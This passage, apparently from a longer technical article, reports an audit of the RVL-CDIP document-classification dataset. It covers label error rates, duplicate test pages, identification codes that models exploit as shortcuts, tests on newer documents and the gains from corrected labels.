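Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the pages labelled "budget" and 3.8% of those labelled "invoice", so the auditors assigned cheques to "budget". Another recurring page contains only a notice that an image is not available online. Of the 494 pages with this notice, 375 are labelled "advertisement", but the auditors ruled that the page belongs to no category because it has nothing to do with advertising. Each of the 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels called all 54 such pages in the test set advertisements, including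 11 that had a different label.

Larson and Leach followed the majority of the labels in the first ruling, but in the second they followed the ordinary meaning of the word against the majority. Most of their criteria take the first approach. They describe what each category contains and did not try to reconstruct what its makers intended. Their error rate therefore mostly measures how far labels depart from the dataset's usual labeling. If a type of document is consistently in an odd category, they count the label as correct, as with business cards under "resume" or requests for campaign contributions under "budget". A company sorting its post might count both as errors.

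One of their experiments shows how much these habits matter. They gave four language models the text of each page and asked for its category. In one version the models were given only the category names, and in another they were also given definitions written to match RVL-CDIP. The table shows accuracy on the test set and on about 1,000 newer documents from other sources.

| Model | RVL-CDIP, names only | RVL-CDIP, with definitions | Newer documents, names only | Newer documents, with definitions |
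|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 70.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 54.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

On RVL-CDIP, the definitions removed up to a fifth of a model's errors. General dictionary definitions changed the first two models' accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the benefit came from knowing how this archive files documents. On the newer documents, the matching definitions didn't clearly help any model, and they made Qwen worse.

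### Reviewing every label

Seven volunteer undergraduates read all 400,000 pages over about two years. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from one category, using that category's criteria, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so remaining mistakes are more likely to be missed errors than false alarms, and the final error rate is probably a slight underestimate. The annotators' agreement on 1,500 pages from five categories had a kappa of 0.74.

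Reading one category at a time helped annotators notice patterns. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", but the team realised that "presentation" had more of them only after reading many documents in both categories. But this procedure resembles the yes-or-no question that led ImageNet's workers to accept any plausible label, so annotators may have accepted some pages that fit another category better.

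The auditors distinguished three kinds of error. A label is "unknown" if the page fits none of the 16 categories, "wrong" if it fits a different one, and "mixed" if it fits the given category and at least one other.

| Category | Unknown | Wrong | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
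| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Handwritten | 9.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

The correct category remained unclear for a further 1% of the pages. About half of the errors are pages that fit no category, so correcting their labels would have required adding categories.

The wrong labels mostly reflect confusion between particular categories. Of the letters that received a new label, 84% became memos, and 87% of the relabelled invoices became budgets. Another team might draw these boundaries differently, but undoing every change from "letter" to "memo" and every change between "invoice" and "budget" would affect only 6,598 pages and leave an error rate of 8.9%.

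The published accuracy of 98.8% counts matches with these faulty labels as correct. A model with that score gives predictions that differ from only 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The review found 3,677 test labels that were wrong or unknown, so the model must have reproduced at least 3,197 of them, or 87%.

#### What a sample had shown

Larson, Lim and Leach (2023), in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, had already checked a sample of 1,000 pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong or unknown and another 1.7% were mixed. The full review found similar rates in the training pages, 9.0% and 1.5%. The two papers disagree on whether the sample came from the training or the test pages, but the rates in the two sets are nearly the same.

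The sample was much less reliable for estimating error rates in individual categories. In the sample, 16.9% of letters had a wrong or unknown label, compared with 30.8% in the full review. Chance explains only about two percentage points of that difference, so the sample of 1,000 pages was large enough. Most of the difference comes from letters that fit no category, whose share rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. The definition of a letter was not yet stable when the sample was reviewed. The auditors revised their criteria before the full review, and annotators may also have applied them more strictly.

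#### What confident learning missed

Larson and Leach also tested whether confident learning could have replaced the review. They applied it to the test set, using predictions from 11 models trained on the original labels. The review had marked 4,719 test labels (11.8%) as faulty or unsure. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the faulty labels.

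Using the models to find labeling errors failed because many of the errors, such as confusing letters with memos, were systematic, and the models had learned them. The review changed the category of 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's words, their positions and the page image, predicted the original wrong label for 76% of these pages and the corrected one for 16%. Of the 11 models, it was the most accurate under the original labels and found the fewest errors.

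The total of 4,719 includes mixed and unsure pages, whose given label may be acceptable. Including them doesn't explain the result, because the method found only 11% to 26% of the labels that the review could correct. The method was still better than chance at choosing pages to check. Reading the 4,719 most suspicious pages would have uncovered 35% to 40% of the faulty labels, compared with about 12% for the same number of random pages.

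### Test pages that also appear in training

At least 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Some of these pairs are two scans of the same sheet. Others are copies of the same form with different entries, which the auditors counted because layout is most of what identifies a document's type.

Standard tools for finding duplicate images look for nearly identical pixels, so they miss both kinds. The auditors instead used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page. A program then compared each pair by its printed details and by its text, and counted the pair as a duplicate only if both were similar enough. On 1,472 pairs that the auditors had judged by hand, this procedure found 83% of the real duplicates with no false alarms. They had tuned the thresholds on these same pairs, so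 there may be a few false alarms elsewhere, but the true share of duplicates is probably above 35.2% because the procedure misses some.

The share of duplicates was 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, which tend to follow templates, but only 4% for handwritten pages. Among the validation pages it was 35.4%, almost the same as in the test set. The duplicates are spread through the whole collection, so another random split would have about as many. Dataset builders have to find the duplicates first, then either remove them or keep each group on the same side of the split.

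Trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages without a known duplicate. These pages might have been harder, so the auditors also tested zero-shot models, which choose among the category names without any training on RVL-CDIP. The zero-shot models that used page images were about equally accurate with and without the duplicates, so most of the trained models' drop in accuracy came from not having seen similar pages in training.

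### Codes stamped on the pages

During the lawsuits, someone stamped an identification code on almost every page. The auditors found one on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. The codes have nothing to do with the type of document, but a classifier given only information about them was right 69.2% of the time. The table shows how its accuracy rose as the auditors added information.

| Information about the codes | Accuracy |
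|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 6.3% |
| Their number, position and size | 42.0% |
| Also their length and their mix of digits and letters | 44.9% |
| Also their format and first characters | 58.4% |
| Also the categories of the training pages with the closest numbers | 66.5% |
| Also a second code on the page and how legible the print is | 69.2% |

Pages with neighbouring numbers often belong to the same category, possibly because the companies kept similar documents in the same files. In the sample, 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages began with the digit 5.

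To test whether models used the codes, the auditors covered them with white patches on the test pages. Image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and the public model Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Zero-shot image models mostly became slightly more accurate, so covering the codes hadn't made the pages harder in general. (One did worse on file folders, where the code is sometimes almost the only thing printed.) Image models trained and tested without codes scored only 0.5 to 1.0 points below those trained and tested with them. The models could therefore do nearly as well without the codes, but they relied on them when they were available. These losses are probably underestimates, because a white patch still shows where the code was.

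### Newer documents from other sources

RVL-CDIP's documents come from one industry and date from before 2007, and nearly all are scans of paper. To see how much this matters, the auditors had collected 1,002 other documents from the web and from a public archive of government and legal papers. Most of these are recent, and many were never on paper. The collection covers 12 of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, and the auditors kept only clear examples.

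Image models trained on the original labels were 22 to 28 points less accurate on these documents than on the test set. LayoutLMv3 fell from 94.8% to 83.7%, and the models that read only text lost 4 to 6 points. The newer documents aren't inherently harder, since SigLIP 2, used as a zero-shot model, classified 93.1% of them correctly, compared with 54.0% of the original test pages. Ranking models by their RVL-CDIP scores would therefore mislead someone choosing one for today's documents.

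### What repairing the labels achieved

The auditors assigned the corrected category where there was one and removed the other pages whose labels were faulty or uncertain. This left 296,605 training pages and 36,446 test pages. They then compared models trained on the original labels with the same models trained on the corrected ones.

| Model | What it reads | Original test | Corrected test, original training | Corrected test, corrected training | Newer documents, original training | Newer documents, corrected training |
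|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| DiT | Image | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| BERT | Text | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, position and image | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

LayoutLMv3's score fell slightly when the auditors corrected only the test set, even though they had removed thousands of doubtful pages. LayoutLMv3 had learned the wrong labels better than the other models in the table, so it lost the most when those labels no longer counted as correct.

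The effect of better training labels is clearest when the test pages stay the same. Training on corrected labels added 2.2 to 2.8 points on the corrected test set. On the newer documents, it added 10 to 16 points for the image models and raised LayoutLMv3 from 83.7% to 97.2%. Larson, Nagy and colleagues had already reported an average gain of 8.1 points on these documents in *Revising RVL-CDIP* (2026). A builder who tested only on RVL-CDIP would have greatly underestimated the value of correcting the labels.

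Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain comes from the "handwritten" category. The newer documents include 176 handwritten pages, of which the model recognised at most 31% when trained on the original labels and 93% when trained on the corrected ones. If all 12 categories count equally, its accuracy rises from 90.0% to 97.2%, about half the gain in the table. One likely cause of the gain is that the review moved 1,772 pages from other categories to "handwritten". But the auditors' rules put a handwritten letter in "handwritten" rather than "letter", and someone else could reasonably do the opposite. The auditors labelled the newer documents by the same criteria, so part of the gain may come from the model learning that rule.

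#### What the repair left unsolved

Image models trained on the corrected labels were still 9 to 20 points less accurate on the newer documents than on the corrected test set. Correcting labels doesn't add recent documents to the training data. Removing the codes from the training pages lowered these models' accuracy on the newer documents by another 1.4 to 3.3 points.

A classifier can do well on the newer documents using images alone. The auditors also trained a simple classifier on image features from SigLIP, which had learned from a huge and varied collection of captioned pictures. With the corrected labels, it reached 95.6% on the newer documents, compared with 86.9% for DiT, whose earlier training used the same tobacco archive. Broad earlier training can therefore make up for much of a dataset's narrowness, but a builder would discover this only by testing on documents from other sources.

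Models also remained poor at recognising documents that belong to none of the categories. The auditors collected 2,915 of these, including court filings and sheet music. For each model, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the newer documents that did belong to a category. With the original labels, the best trained model still accepted about 60% of the documents that belonged to none. LayoutLMv3 trained on corrected labels accepted 48%. Correct labels had made the models more confident about both groups, and the dataset had no "none of these" examples they could learn from.

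### How the faults interact

If each fault had a separate effect, a reader could correct a published score by adding up the adjustments. For LayoutLM, correcting the labels and retraining changed the test score by +3.3 points, removing the codes by −0.8, and removing the duplicated test pages by −2.4. The sum is

3.3 − 0.8 − 2.4 = +0.1 points.

With all three repairs together, the score rose 1.8 points, from 93.4% to 95.2%. For every retrained model, the combined effect was 1.2 to 1.8 points better than the sum of the repairs' separate effects.

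Most of this difference comes from the labels and the duplicates. Of the test pages without a duplicate, 13.1% had a faulty or unsure label, compared with 9.4% of the pages with a duplicate. Removing only the duplicates therefore increases the share of such labels in the test set, which causes part of the apparent loss.

The effect of the codes also depended on the labels. Covering the codes lowered image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on the test pages whose labels were unknown, mixed or unsure, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. If the content of a page doesn't support its label, a model can still guess the label from where the page was in the archive. Once the auditors corrected the labels and retrained the models, covering the codes lowered the image models' scores by at most 1.5 points. A team that had studied only the codes might have spent its effort erasing them, even though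 correcting the labels removed most of the problem.

Accuracy on RVL-CDIP also depends on how researchers extract the text. The dataset contains scanned images without machine-readable text, so researchers run optical character recognition (OCR) themselves. Replacing Tesseract, a free OCR program, with Amazon's Textract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, and correcting the labels changed this gap by less than half a point. Published scores for successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Differences this small don't show which model is better when researchers use different OCR programs.

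Larson and Leach still recommend that researchers use RVL-CDIP, in its repaired form and together with newer documents, because it is the largest shared test of its kind. This is reasonable for comparing models, but someone who needs a classifier for a particular office would learn more from a few hundred of that office's own documents.

### What it cost and what a smaller team could copy

At one minute per page, reading 400,000 pages once would take almost 6,700 hours. Larson and Leach don't expect most datasets to receive such a review, and they argue that the same checks take far less work while the dataset is being built. Several parts of their audit take little work even on a finished dataset.

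The quickest test is to predict the labels from the file names. RVL-CDIP's files are named after the stamped codes, and a classifier that saw only those names was right 68.8% of the time, almost as often as the one that used the codes on the pages. This test needs no images or human readers. A team could also include folder names, dates and each file's supplier. High accuracy means that the labels are related to how people gathered the data, and the team can then look for visible traces of this, such as stamps or borders.

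The search for duplicates also takes little work, since the auditors judged only about 1,500 pairs by hand. A small team can use an existing image model to list the closest training examples for each test example, then read a few hundred of the most similar pairs. Running a zero-shot model as a control is similarly easy. If erasing a suspected cue lowers the scores of trained models but not those of the zero-shot model, the trained models probably relied on it.

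To check the labels, a team could start with 100 random pages from each of the 16 categories. This takes about 27 hours at one minute per page and measures an overall error rate near 10% to within about 1.5 points. The margin for a single category is wider, about nine points for one as bad as "letter", but still narrow enough to distinguish the error rate for letters from that for resumes. The team should reread the first pages once its criteria have settled, because the early sample of letters shows how much a change in the criteria can affect the results.

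The remaining effort can then go to the worst categories. "Letter", "invoice", "budget" and "questionnaire" make up a quarter of RVL-CDIP but contain 63% of the labels that the review could correct. *Addressing Data Annotation Errors and Leakage in the RVL-CDIP Document Classification Corpus* also describes extending a partial review by training a program on the hand-checked batches to look for outliers in the rest. Such a program can still miss systematic errors, as confident learning did.

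Reviewers can check every page of a small dataset. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) inspected all 3,482 pages of a collection from the same archive. After writing guidelines, they found that 11.7% of the pages had an improper label and 16.7% had several valid ones. The paper also reports that the archive's own records list more than one of the dataset's ten categories for 134 of the pages, although the dataset gives each page a single label. Comparing a dataset with its source records can therefore reveal disputed cases before anyone starts reading.
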